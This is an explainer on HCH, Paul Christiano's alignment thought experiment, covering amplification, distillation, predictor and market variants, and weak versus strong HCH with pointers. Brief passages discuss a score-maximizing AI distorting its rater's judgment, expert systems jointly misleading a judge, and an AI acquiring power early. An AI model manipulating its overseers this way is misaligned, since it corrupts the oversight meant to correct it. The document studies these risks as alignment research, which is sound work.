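# HCH: a person who can consult copies of himself, and why alignment researchers defined it

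## The problem HCH was meant to solve

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. In it, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers as he would if he had the same machine. Paul Christiano named the process in January 2016. He has a doctorate in learning theory and ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Christiano became interested in such a process because of a limit on how developers can train AI systems.

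Developers have two main ways to train a system on human judgment. One is imitation, in which they collect answers that people wrote and train the system to produce similar ones. A model trained on a doctor's written replies to patients learns to write the reply that doctor would have written. The other is to have people score what the system does. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, another writer's explainer of Christiano's programme, describes a system that optimizes for the rating, say from 1 to 5, that a person would give each action if he just saw it happen.

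Both methods fail at roughly the point where a task becomes too hard for the person. The imitating model does about as well as the doctor did in the minutes she had, and a rater cannot usefully score a plan they do not understand. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up a large class of things the AI might have done for them.

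In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) considered and rejected some obvious solutions. A developer could give the system a simple goal, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, but simple goals leave out most of what people care about, and listing everything they care about would be a massive project in itself. A developer also can't train on real outcomes when the ones that matter arrive years or decades later.

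### Amplification, distillation and factored cognition

A person who cannot answer a large question can often answer the smaller ones it depends on. Christiano gives an example in *Implementing our considered judgment*, a post from his AI control blog that the website Arbital reproduces. The length of a flight depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew. The crew's competence depends on that of each member, which in turn depends on many psychological facts. Someone who had good answers to the most detailed questions could use them to answer the broader ones, and eventually to estimate the length of the flight.

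Amplification turns this habit into a procedure for making a stronger answerer out of a weak one, A. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano supposes that A, when asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, replies that it doesn't know. A person then gets the same question and twenty seconds to answer it, during which he can call A as often as he likes. He asks A how to measure solubility, and A replies that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. He asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), then answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano writes A⁺ for the combined system of person and A, whose answer is whatever the person has come up with when the time runs out.

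Christiano lets A⁺ take up to a day, while A takes a second. To speed it up, a developer uses distillation, which trains one fast model to reproduce what the slow amplified system does. The person can then consult the new model in place of A, which gives a still better amplified system, and the developer trains another model to reproduce that one. A day has room for 86,400 consecutive one-second calls. If a distilled model could do a whole day's work with A in one second, then a second day spent calling that model would equal 86,400 days, or about 237 years, of work with A. This is an upper limit, because real training would lose something at every round.

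Christiano thought the amplification step might be feasible for two reasons. The person starts with a system only slightly weaker than the one he has to produce, and he can use far more time and computation than the system he is improving. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted the first reason in a comment under Christiano's post. He argued that if having a weaker system helped much by itself, one could start with a neural network with random weights and amplify it all the way up. He was more hopeful about the extra time and computation. Another commenter, Chris Leong, pointed out that a worse system may sometimes amplify better than a good one, so picking the best model at each round might not produce the best final result, but nobody in the thread offered a rule for choosing which model to amplify.

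All of this depends on the hope, which researchers came to call factored cognition, that people can split hard thinking into short pieces, that someone can do each piece without knowing the rest, and that the combined results still solve the problem. The question about solubility splits easily, but Christiano gives a textbook as a hard case. Suppose that each copy of a person works for a single day, that the person has never encountered calculus, and that the copies together must write a very good textbook on general relativity. There may be no way to teach him the theory in a day, so the copies would have to write correct sentences about it although none of them understands it, with the understanding somehow spread across all of them. Christiano says only that this sounds like a hard problem. The example seems a fairly good test of the hope, since much of the work people would want from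 a very capable AI is more like writing the textbook than answering the question about salt.

The loop of amplification and distillation also doesn't specify what system it should eventually produce. Each round defines a system only as an improvement on the last one, but a developer deciding whether to trust the final product needs a description of what the rounds are meant to approach. Christiano had been trying to write such a description since 2012, before he had the loop in this form. *Capability amplification* came after HCH and refers to it.

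### Indirect normativity

The first attempt belongs to an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of listing the values. A related proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, is to build an AI around what humanity would want if it knew more.

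In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out to make one such definition exact. He claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Roughly, the construction starts with detailed measurements of one person's brain and defines a mathematical model of that person as whatever a brute-force search finds to explain them. The modelled person then thinks for as long as he likes in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power. At the end the process outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number large. The person inside can make the number depend on anything he chooses, including how well the outside world is going, so in effect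 he writes the AI's goal. The AI never has to run the simulation, only to reason about what it would output. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay on a personal blog, compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which takes one line to define and is very hard to compute.

Readers on the forum LessWrong criticized the proposal in a long discussion thread, *Formalizing value extrapolation*. One of them imagined being shut in a box for life to settle a single moral question, and thought he might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would begin by building himself a very pleasant place to work, and perhaps a community of colleagues. But he himself pointed out that the person would soon realize he was living in a hypothetical, which might change his views on how much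 people in hypotheticals matter. Other readers expected the person to get distracted by simulated pleasures and put off the work forever. Another objected that founding a society of simulated people while keeping its values and his own from drifting is far too much for one person.

Another objection was that an AI given the definition might be unable to work out what it implies. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain measurements, a short scrambled code from which a brute-force search could in principle recover them. The definition would still pick out the same person, and he would presumably still consider torture bad, but an AI that could not break the code could not infer this from the definition alone. Christiano hoped that an AI would notice it could learn how the definition behaves by watching people or asking them. Yet he later said the basic concern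 was that an AI might be able to acquire power well before it could reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser worry for him was that the definition depends on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike real ones.

The 2012 formalization specified the goal in something like program code, but left vague nearly everything that happens between the start of the simulation and its output. It also gave developers no training signal, because nobody can look up the simulation's output and tell the AI whether it guessed right.

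### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's blog posts from the following years start with how an AI is trained. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes an AI, Arthur, who takes the actions that his overseer, Hugh, would rate highly. An action's rating is what Hugh would say if, instead of Arthur taking the action, someone asked Hugh how good it was. This approach has the same limit as before, since Arthur can only be as good as Hugh's ratings.

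Christiano gets around this by letting Hugh consult Arthur while deciding on a rating. Arthur's advice is also an action, so Hugh oversees that too, again with Arthur's help, and so on without end. Christiano says this defines the whole infinite regress before Arthur has taken any action. No one has to write the regress out, because Arthur learns to predict Hugh's answers from the occasions when Hugh is actually asked. Each time Arthur proposes something, there is some chance that a developer will put the question to Hugh. Early on, Arthur is a poor assistant and Hugh is more or less on his own, but as Arthur improves, so do the ratings he learns from.

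The short post takes for granted that a weak overseer who thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly smarter than himself, and that this stays true at every later step. It doesn't limit how long Hugh thinks or restrict the form of his questions. Christiano expected that technology, rather than the overseer, would eventually limit Arthur's intelligence, but he did not describe what Hugh's ratings would look like by then.

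### Considered judgment

*Implementing our considered judgment* does describe it, and is the forerunner closest to HCH. In Christiano's setup, questions and answers are files of at most one gigabyte. A person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it, during which he may write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend. He also has a black box, J, which instantly answers any question he gives it. Rᴶ(Q) is the answer he hands in at the end. J reflects his considered judgment if J = Rᴶ, meaning that the box already gives the answers he would give with its help. More reflection of the same kind would then change nothing. Christiano notes that at least one such J always exists, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, provided its answers may be random.

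Chess shows what the box adds. To decide whether White wins from some position, the person lists White's possible moves and asks J whether White wins after each one. If the answer is yes for any move, White wins. J's answers are justified in the same way, by answers about positions one move later, until the game reaches checkmate, which the person can recognize unaided. As long as he handles repeated positions carefully, he gets perfect answers about chess without ever looking more than one move ahead. He can do long calculations the same way, by performing one step, writing the intermediate state into a new question, and asking J for the result from there.

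Christiano also describes his doubts in detail. A four-year-old with such a box would have no better views on political economy than before, because he would not think to ask how to approach the question. Adults may be in the same position relative to some wiser being. Christiano replies that there may be a threshold of competence that adults given a few days have passed and small children have not. This seems right for chess. For political economy, he claims only a good chance that it is right, but thinks our considered judgment is at least likely to be much wiser than we are.

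Christiano also worried about what else might satisfy the equation J = Rᴶ. An answer might be so corrupting that anyone who reads it gives that same answer to whatever question he was working on. A box that always returned this answer would satisfy the equation. Christiano thought this extreme case unlikely, partly because a person can answer some questions without using the box. He was more concerned that milder corruption could spread through related questions. His proposed defence was for the person to ask J, before reading an answer, whether reading it would lead him into a mistake. This works only if checking removes errors faster than it introduces them, which Christiano believed on intuition.

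Unlike the 2012 definition, this one came with a way to train a system towards it. Christiano assumed a very powerful prediction program with access to a log of past questions and answers, and let J(Q) be its prediction of the entry that would follow Q. In 99 cases out of 100, the program's prediction is used as it is. In the remaining case, the person also works through a training question, consulting J as he goes, and his answer enters the log. A perfect predictor would then satisfy J = Rᴶ.

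Christiano found a flaw in his first version, which drew the training questions at random. Nearly all random files are gibberish, so a predictor could be wrong about every meaningful question and still be right almost every time. The person might also behave oddly if a random file happened to contain a sensible question about scientific method. In the second version, the program therefore learns to predict which questions will come up during the work, and the training questions come from those predictions. The argument still needs a predictor far better than any that existed then, and Christiano said that a realistic one would force him to scale back his ambitions.

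By January 2016 he had described much the same regress several times, each time combined with other components such as an unlimited computer, a rating scheme or an ideal predictor. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* he mentions these many earlier variants and says he finds the idea easier to think about with "a nice handle". He wanted the handle for a person's "enlightened judgment", and the problem was to define, without the other components, exactly what a person would answer after as much careful thought as they wanted.

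## The first definition, January 2016

Christiano's definition of HCH, published on 29 January 2016, describes a person, Hugh, and a machine that answers any question Q exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Christiano credited Yudkowsky with suggesting a recursive acronym. Its expansion, "humans consulting humans consulting humans" and so on without end, also describes the process.

The definition is short as an equation too. Write H for Hugh, and let A be an answering policy, meaning any rule that gives an answer to each question. Let Hᴬ(Q) be the answer that H gives to Q when he can consult A. Then HCH is a policy A for which

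A(Q) = Hᴬ(Q) for every question Q.

Apart from the letters, this is the equation J = Rᴶ from Christiano's account of considered judgment. He dropped the surrounding details, such as the gigabyte files, the few days of working time and the very powerful predictor. Some of those details have to be specified before anyone can say what HCH would answer. Christiano posted a version of the definition on LessWrong in November 2018, and Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment that HCH is a family of schemes, which vary in who the person is and how long each copy of him gets to think. Harth thought it unclear whether any person, given an hour per copy, would produce superintelligent answers this way, since that depends on some version of factored cognition being true.

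On Arbital, Christiano describes HCH as the best precisely specified model of a person's enlightened judgment, but also as "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

### A small tree

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses a multiplication problem to show how the copies work together. The review is by Ought, a research organization that studied how people can break tasks into parts. In Ought's version, H is a worker with 15 minutes for each task. He sees a workspace with his question, any sub-questions he has asked so far and their answers, and a space for his reply.

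Someone asks H for 351 × 5019. He notices that 351 is 300 + 50 + 1, so he asks one copy of himself for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019. Their answers, 1,505,700 and 250,950, appear in his workspace. He works out 1 × 5019 himself. He then asks a third copy to add the three numbers and replies with the result, 1,761,669.

Ought describes only the top copy's work, but every other copy has the same kind of workspace and may ask his own sub-questions. In the table, the copy who receives 300 × 5019 asks one sub-question.

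| Copy | Sees | Asks | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 × 5019 | 300 × 5019, then 50 × 5019, then 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 | 1,761,669 |
| 2 | 300 × 5019 | 3 × 5019 | 1,505,700 |
| 3 | 3 × 5019 | nothing | 15,057 |
| 4 | 50 × 5019 | nothing | 250,950 |
| 5 | 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 | nothing | 1,761,669 |

The equation holds in every row. If the original question had been 300 × 5019, H would have done exactly what copy 2 does, because copy 2 is the same person with the same machine. Copy 4 doesn't know that anyone is interested in 351, and he doesn't need to. Copy 1 has to wait for two answers before he can write his last sub-question, so Ought assumes, at least when thinking about the abstract problem, that answers come back immediately. Otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within copy 1's 15 minutes, and there would be little point in asking.

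Ought describes such a tree as an algorithm that solves a task with at most *n* calls to H. This tree uses five calls. HCH is the limiting case, where *n* has no bound.

### What the extra copies are for

H could have done that multiplication alone with a pencil, so a reader might wonder why he needs copies of himself. Richard Kennaway asked Christiano this on LessWrong. He argued that if the real Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, then the simulated Hugh must do the same, and so must the Hugh that he consults. If the real Hugh doesn't ask, the machine sits unused. If the regress does stop at some level, Kennaway asked, what makes the Hugh at that level able to answer when the one above him could only ask, and does he know which level he is on? And if all the others just relay his answer, why couldn't Hugh have given it in the first place?

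Another reader, Vaniver, agreed that many strategies fail. If Hugh passes on his question unchanged, he creates an infinite chain of copies in which nobody does any work. Endless questions also make it unclear whether the equation still has a single solution. But Hugh can instead answer a question when he is able to, and split it and ask about the parts when it is too complicated. The copies then do different things because they have different questions. Copy 3 in the multiplication stops because 3 × 5019 is easy, and he would stop there whether or not he knew he was at the bottom.

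Vaniver's example was a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three smaller results, lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each of them. The copy who gets A is also stuck, but he could prove it with Aa, Ab and Ac, so he asks for those. The copy who gets Aa sends back a proof. Once the copy working on A knows which of his three lemmas hold, which fail and which remain undecided, he either writes up a conclusion about A or asks something new. If B and C split in the same way, the conjecture uses 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 copies. If each works for an hour, they do 13 hours of mathematics in total.

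A copy has to be able to report that he made no progress, so that whoever asked him can try another approach. Hugh may also find that question A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Vaniver suggested attaching to each question a count of the divisions that came before it, or even the whole chain of questions that led to it, so that a copy could notice he was going in a circle.

Kennaway accepted that Hugh could avoid the infinite regress by asking only questions smaller than his own, in some ordering that guarantees the chain of questions ends, and doing the rest of the work himself. But he could not see what this gained unless the machine simulated Hugh faster than Hugh could think. Even then, he wrote, Hugh would get the same answer he would have reached unaided, only sooner.

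He seems right that the copies know nothing that Hugh doesn't. But Hugh could work out far more mathematics alone in ten years than in an hour, and Christiano introduced HCH to describe something like Hugh after those ten years. If the tree gives Hugh, in one sitting, the answer he would otherwise have reached after years of careful thought, it has done what Christiano wanted. A better reason for doubt is that the tree may not reach that answer. A person who spends 13 hours on a conjecture remembers in the last hour what he tried in the first, while the copy who receives Aa knows only as much of the earlier work as the question includes. Copies in Vaniver's version also communicate mainly with the copy above and the copies below, so they might prove the same lemma thousands of times if it is useful in many parts of the proof.

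### Predictors in place of perfect copies

Nobody can build the machine in the definition, since it would have to imitate a person perfectly. Christiano called HCH an "inaccessible ideal" and defined three versions of it that use things developers could obtain.

One version uses a prediction algorithm called P, and Christiano defines HCH-P as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH-P. He warns that this is totally different from P's prediction of HCH, although the two phrases look similar.

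Suppose that in the multiplication example P makes one error, returning 250,590 for 50 × 5019 instead of 250,950. A person who consults P about the parts will then add 1,505,700, 250,590 and 5,019 and answer that 351 × 5019 is 1,761,309. A person would give this answer after consulting HCH-P, so it is the correct prediction for P, even though the product is wrong by 360. If P's task were to predict HCH, the correct prediction would still be 1,761,669, because the copies in HCH consult exact imitations of Hugh rather than P.

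Christiano accordingly expected HCH-P to make worse predictions in general, but it is easier to implement. A developer can have a person answer questions with the current version of P, record his answers, and train P on them. No one can record HCH's answers, so a predictor with HCH as its target would have to work out by reasoning alone what an enormous imaginary tree of copies would conclude. The AI in Christiano's 2012 formalization similarly had to reason about a simulation that nobody could run.

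Harth described how a developer might build HCH-P in stages. P first learns to predict the person working alone. In each later round, the person consults the system from the round before, and P learns to predict what he says. HCH-P is the limit of this sequence, which developers can approach but never reach because each round needs its own training run. Harth's wording has P predict the previous system itself, but taken literally, that would only copy the system without improving it.

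### Maximizing a person's score

In max-HCH, a reinforcement learner, A, replaces the predictor. A reinforcement learner tries outputs and learns to produce those that earn a high score. A person scores A's outputs and may consult max-HCH while deciding on the score. This is similar to the arrangement with Hugh and Arthur, in which Arthur helps Hugh rate Arthur's own actions.

Christiano draws the parallel contrast in the Arbital version of his text, where A could maximize the score that HCH itself would assign. He thought this much more likely to lead to good actions than max-HCH, presumably because the judge would be the ideal tree and not a person with an imperfect assistant. But nobody can tell A what score HCH gave, so A can't be trained conventionally.

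Christiano notes that maximizing HCH's score is essentially one of his older proposals. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an agent picks whichever action its operator would consider best "upon reflection", and he says that a formal version needs to define both the operator and the reflection. HCH could define the reflection, but it still gives the developer no scores to train on. In ordinary supervised training, someone has to actually carry out the reflection. Christiano suggests sessions of perhaps a week between people and existing AI systems, and calls it a big open question whether people would know enough afterward to judge what the AI proposes.

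He had some grounds for hope. He argued that a person judging an AI's action needs to know only what the AI knows. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the AI for choosing well, we only need to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, even though we could find out which one does with enough reflection. A week with good assistants might be enough to work out the likelier box, though it would be far too little to judge a whole future lasting billions of years.

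But a system that maximizes a score also has an incentive to influence the scorer. Christiano points out that such a system might find actions that distort a person's judgment as soon as he looks at them, and that some researchers consider this a reason to reject the approach. This incentive is weaker in HCH-P, where P tries to match an answer that the person writes himself.

### Betting on what a person would say

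Christiano's remaining version replaces the algorithm with a market. Market HCH is the market's prediction of what a person will say after consulting that same market. The 2016 text doesn't explain how such a market would run, but *Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2014) describes a betting scheme that gives some idea.

In that scheme Alice and Bob disagree about, say, the minimum wage, and both want to convince Judy, who has little time. They bet on what Judy would believe if she heard the arguments. Suppose each is confident enough to risk $2 to win $1. Judy can take both bets, collect $2 from the loser and pay $1 to the winner, so she makes $1 whichever way she decides. With larger stakes the profit pays for her time, and she hears the arguments. If Alice and Bob will bet at nearly the same odds, Judy can skip the arguments and use those odds.

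The scheme becomes more like HCH when people can also bet on the steps of an argument. Suppose Bob lies about the number of trees in North America and Alice disputes his figure. She asks for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. If Bob lies about the United States, they split it at the Mississippi, and they keep splitting until the dispute is about the trees on one hill, which is easy to settle. At each step, Judy can see from the odds what she would have believed if she had checked.

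Christiano wanted to replace dollars with minutes of Judy's attention. As a rule of thumb, the stake on each of N comparable claims should be no more than 1/√N of her total minutes, or luck would matter too much. If Judy has 100 minutes and there are 100 claims, the limit is 10 minutes per claim. The bets can then cover 1,000 minutes of argument, ten times what she has.

A LessWrong user called cousin_it objected that the odds would mostly reflect whether Alice or Bob was richer and could afford more risk. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as one of them can risk as much as Judy's time is worth. He conceded that the betting won't protect Judy if every expert wants to mislead her in the same direction, so the scheme relies on some experts arguing for the truth because it is true. That seems a lot to assume if the experts are very intelligent machines, as Christiano intended.

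### Guarded people and capable systems

Christiano hoped that each of the three versions would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market participants inside it, while staying aligned with the person's enlightened judgment. He added that the person would have to be suitably prudent and wise.

The definitions limit how capable these systems can be. HCH-P can't be more capable than P, because it consists of P's predictions. Christiano said he didn't know whether the systems would reach that limit. His intuition was that max-HCH probably could. He called the other two "much dicier" on Arbital, and in the text he posted on LessWrong in 2018 his intuition was that they probably couldn't. He doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that P may have learned things the person would never come up with, even with help. HCH-P can't use them, because P only predicts what the person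 would say. A learner in max-HCH can propose an idea that no person would have had, as long as a person with assistance can recognize it as good, but this also lets it propose ideas that only look good.

Christiano was equally unsure whether the systems would keep reflecting the person's judgment. He suggested that HCH could serve as the standard for this, which helps only if HCH is a good model of enlightened judgment. Other researchers later disputed that it is.

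Christiano also saw a tension between the two hopes. The more guarded the person is, the more likely the system is to reflect his interests, but the less it can do. In the earlier example, P gets 50 × 5019 wrong, and a trusting Hugh copies its answer, 250,590, into his sum and gets the product wrong. A more guarded Hugh also asks for half of 501,900, which should be the same number, and if P gets that right, he sees that the two answers disagree. The check uses an extra question and some of his 15 minutes. A still more suspicious Hugh could ignore the machine and multiply by hand, but then the system would be no more capable than he is on his own. Arithmetic is easy to check, but when the answer is a design for a particle accelerator, Hugh may have no second way to ask, and must either rely on something he can't test or do without it. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could build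 a system that was both capable and faithful to him.

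## Weak and strong HCH

In Christiano's 2016 definition, a copy of H receives a question, returns one answer and is then gone. Researchers now call this weak HCH. Christiano later described strong HCH, in which a message can contain pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or for copies of H. A copy can pass on a pointer without reading the message it stands for, and can return to a copy he has already consulted.

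Weak HCH can only work on questions short enough for one copy to read. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which is too long to give to the first copy. At one element a second, a copy with 15 minutes can read 900 elements, while the whole list would take about 278 hours. He can't split the list among other copies either, because he would have to read it first. Allowing longer questions would raise the limit (in Christiano's account of considered judgment, each question could be a one-gigabyte file), but some lists will always be too long.

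Weak HCH also loses whatever a copy learned but didn't put in his answer. Suppose a copy spends his 15 minutes on a question and replies "probably not". If the person who asked wants to know why, he has to ask a new copy, who starts from scratch.

Notes help with this. Ought describes a simple scheme, iteration, in which each copy leaves notes for the next. With three calls to H it looks like this:

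H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Here x is the problem, the number is how many calls remain, and "init" is the blank page that the innermost copy starts from. That copy works on the problem and hands his partial answer to the copy outside him, who revises it and hands it on. Ought considers this much more powerful than asking H once. But each copy must be able to read the notes he receives and write his own in the time he has.

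In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu argues that even weak HCH could do as much mental work as the whole US economy. A series of copies can stand in for one person thinking for a long time, so a tree of copies can stand in for a team of such people, then a team of teams, and eventually any corporation. The first step depends heavily on the notes, because a copy knows about the earlier work only from reading them.

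### Pointers to messages

In Ought's notation, square brackets turn part of a question into a separate message. For the multiplication in the earlier example, H could ask "What is [300] * [5019]?" The next copy then sees only this:

What is #1 * #2?

He can view #2 and see the number 5019. Or he can leave both pointers closed and ask another copy, "Is #1 equal to 1?" If the answer is yes, he can reply with #2 without learning which number he was asked about.

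This is a waste of effort with two small numbers, but #1 could also stand for a whole book. Ought represents a book as a linked list, in which each item comes with a pointer to the next. Ought's H reads a few sentences at a time, but suppose that each item is a page and someone asks H to summarize a 400-page book, #1. He views #1 and sees the first page and the pointer #2, which stands for the rest of the book. He asks a new copy to summarize #2. That copy sees page 2 and the pointer #3, and asks another copy to summarize #3. This continues until the last copy sees page 400 and no pointer, so he summarizes the page and replies. The copy before him combines this summary with page 399, and so on back to the first copy, who combines page 1 with a summary of the other pages.

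This takes 400 copies, none of whom reads more than a page and a summary. A longer book would need more copies, but no copy would have to read more. The result may still be poor, because the copy on page 399 doesn't know what happened on page 12 and may leave out the detail on his own page that explains it. He could look back if each copy also passed on the pointer #1, but he would first have to suspect there was something to look for.

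Replies can contain pointers too, which makes it possible to sort the million elements. Ought doesn't spell out a method, but the first copy could ask for the list in two halves and receive the pointers #2 and #3. He then asks one copy to sort #2 and another to sort #3, gets back #4 and #5, and asks a third to merge them, all without seeing any of the elements. The copies below him do the same with shorter lists, and after 20 halvings each list has a single element. To merge two sorted lists, a copy only has to compare their first elements, ask another copy to merge what is left, and reply with the smaller element followed by a pointer to the rest.

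Ought built a working version of some of this, a command-line program called *Patchwork* in which a user plays H. He can ask a sub-question, write on a scratchpad, unlock a pointer or reply. A locked pointer appears as a dollar sign and a number, and its text is hidden until he unlocks it. One sample question is whether the list [[a] [[b] [[c] [[d] []]]]] is sorted. The brackets group each element with everything that follows it, so the user can deal with the front of the list and pass on the rest in a sub-question.

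In *Patchwork*, a user can pass on a pointer to an answer before the answer exists. He can ask one question, put the pointer to its answer into a second question, and put the pointer to that answer into a third. He only has to wait when he unlocks the third answer. But if nobody can answer the first question, some copy further along receives "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Ought suggested preparing for both success and failure each time someone asks a question, starting with whichever seems more likely, but left this for future work.

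### Going back to a copy

*Patchwork* has pointers to messages and to finished workspaces, but Ought's list of its features doesn't include follow-up questions to a copy. Ought credits these questions to Christiano's post "Strong HCH" and writes the pointers to copies with an @ sign. @1 points to a copy who has not yet received any message. H asks @1 for the size of a football field and gets back the answer (4,351 square metres for an American field) and a new pointer, @2, to the same copy in his state after that exchange. H can then ask @2, "What about a soccer field?" and get the answer 7,140 square metres and another pointer, @3.

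The second question makes sense to @2 because he remembers the first one. If H sent it to @1, @1 wouldn't understand it. But @1 is still available as he was at the start, like a saved position in a computer game, so H can ask him a different question or ask @2 a second follow-up. If H asks @2 about a tennis court, the reply comes with a new pointer to a copy who has discussed football and tennis but never soccer.

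H can also put these pointers into messages. In one of Ought's examples, H tells @1 to let @2 and @3 debate a question, #1, and return a list of their arguments. Christiano gives the example of a message requesting the smallest element of a list according to a particular copy, so the recipient knows whose judgment to use.

Sometimes the copy who receives a question needs to follow up. For example, the copy working on the football field may wonder which unit to answer in. Ought handles this by giving him a pointer to the tree of questions above him. He asks another copy which unit would be most useful in that context, rather than reading the tree himself, and is told square metres.

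All of this assumes that someone can save a copy's state and resume it more than once. Christiano assumes a digital agent, which developers can duplicate exactly. Ought wanted to use real people, whose state can't be saved, so it proposed giving each message to whichever worker is free, along with a record of the conversation so far. The worker who gets the soccer question can see that an earlier worker asked for the length of an American football field, learned that it is 109.1 metres, and replied with the area. He can't see any thoughts that worker didn't write down. With real workers, then, strong HCH depends on notes much as weak HCH does.

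### Why messages never change

Christiano and Ought both make messages immutable, as in functional programming, so nobody can change one once it is written. If H asks for the list #1 in sorted order, he gets a new pointer, #2, and #1 still refers to the unsorted list. Copies are immutable too, so @1 remains available after H has moved on to @3.

Computers work well with data that change, but Ought keeps messages fixed so that H's job stays simple. It describes that job as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." H can try to do this knowing only the question in front of him. If he could overwrite messages, he would also have to consider everyone else who was using them, and he can't see those people or what they are doing.

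Suppose one copy is counting the elements of #1 while another removes its duplicates. If the second copy deletes them from #1 itself, the count depends on which copy is quicker. If he has to return a new list, the count is correct either way. Christiano adds that ordinary programs avoid such accidents through conventions about who may change what, which differ from program to program. The designer of HCH would have to give H one set of conventions at the start that suited every task he might get, whereas H already has a rough idea of what an accurate and helpful answer is.

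Zhu's FAQ describes strong HCH differently, with copies that can communicate with each other directly and can read from and write to a shared external memory. Zhu compares the copies to ants in a colony, each doing small jobs for a larger system that has accumulated more knowledge than any of them. He says he is still somewhat confused about the details. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views, while noting many small points he might have put differently. It isn't clear whether the writable memory was one of them.

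The two accounts are more similar than they sound, because copies can imitate a shared memory using messages that never change. Each copy receives a pointer to the current version of the memory and returns a pointer to a new version along with his answer. If two copies start from the same version, they will produce different new versions, which whoever consulted them has to reconcile. If every copy could write to the same memory, one might overwrite another's work without anyone noticing. Direct communication is more limited under Christiano's rules than Zhu's wording suggests. If two copies both have the pointer @2, each can talk to the copy it refers to, but neither conversation affects the other.

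Ought considered letting H edit a workspace, and its example shows how this can lose information. H is working out how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. His workspace has two slots, one with the volume of a dime (0.34 cubic centimetres) and one with a pointer to a list of five ways to approach the problem. He asks for all five approaches to be tried and puts the results in the first slot, which erases the volume of the dime. H may still remember the number, but a different worker who takes the next turn sees only the latest version of the workspace.

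Editing would also make it easier to repair mistakes. In an ordinary tree, an intermediate copy's reply is final, so an error in it can reach the top if nobody above him is careful. Ought's alternative keeps every workspace open after it has produced a reply. For example, a question about the number of cars in the US starts with the answer "I don't know", and workers take turns making small improvements. When someone changes an answer, the system marks the workspace that used it as stale, so that another worker will revise that workspace too. In *Patchwork* Ought kept everything immutable but said it would reconsider if this turned out to be too inconvenient. Immutability is inconvenient when a user sets off a large tree of work and then realizes he should have phrased the question differently. He can't edit the question, so he has to ask a new one with a pointer to the old work and hope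 that the copies who receive it can reuse some of that work.

Immutable messages do have one practical benefit, which is that they can save the copies from redoing work such as Vaniver's repeated lemmas. *Patchwork* stores identical messages once, and Ought assumes that H always does the same thing when he sees the same workspace, so the program can record what the user did and repeat it without asking him. If messages could change, a recorded answer might no longer be right. But this saves work only when two copies see exactly the same workspace, and two copies who need the same lemma may well word it differently.

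### One copy for each step of a program

With pointers, the copies can run any computer program. The usual way to show this is with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. At each step it follows the rules to write a new symbol, move the head one place left or right, and possibly change its internal state. Ought suggests having each copy of H carry out one step.

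*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post with proofs about how hard a problem various schemes could solve, explains how to do this. It represents the tape as two linked lists that meet at the head, one for everything to the left and one for everything to the right. Each copy applies one rule and passes the new position to the next copy.

A machine that adds one to a binary number is a small example. It starts at the last digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0, it writes 1 and stops. The number here is 1011 (eleven). The pointer #1 stands for "1, then #2", #2 for "0, then #3", and #3 for the remaining digit, 1.

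| Copy | Digit under the head | Left of the head | Right of the head | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | #1 | nothing | Writes 0 and stores it as #4. Views #1 and finds 1, then #2. Asks copy 2 to continue. |
| 2 | 1 | #2 | #4 | Writes 0 and stores "0, then #4" as #5. Views #2 and finds 0, then #3. Asks copy 3 to continue. |
| 3 | 0 | #3 | #5 | Writes 1 and stops. Replies with #3, then 1, then #5. |

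Copy 3's reply stands for 1100, which is twelve in binary. He never opened #3, which held a single digit. If it had held a million digits, the same three copies would have finished the sum with no extra work.

Ought mentions a single list with pointers in both directions as another way to store the tape. This is awkward when messages can't change, because to alter one digit, a copy would have to write a new item, then new neighbours that point to it, and so on until he had rewritten the whole tape. Two lists that meet at the head avoid this problem.

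Weak HCH can run the same machine if each copy writes out the entire tape in his question to the next, but only until the tape is too long for one copy to read and write out again. Strong HCH's pointers remove this limit, and the post's proof covers every machine known to halt. This puts strong HCH in a larger complexity class than weak HCH.

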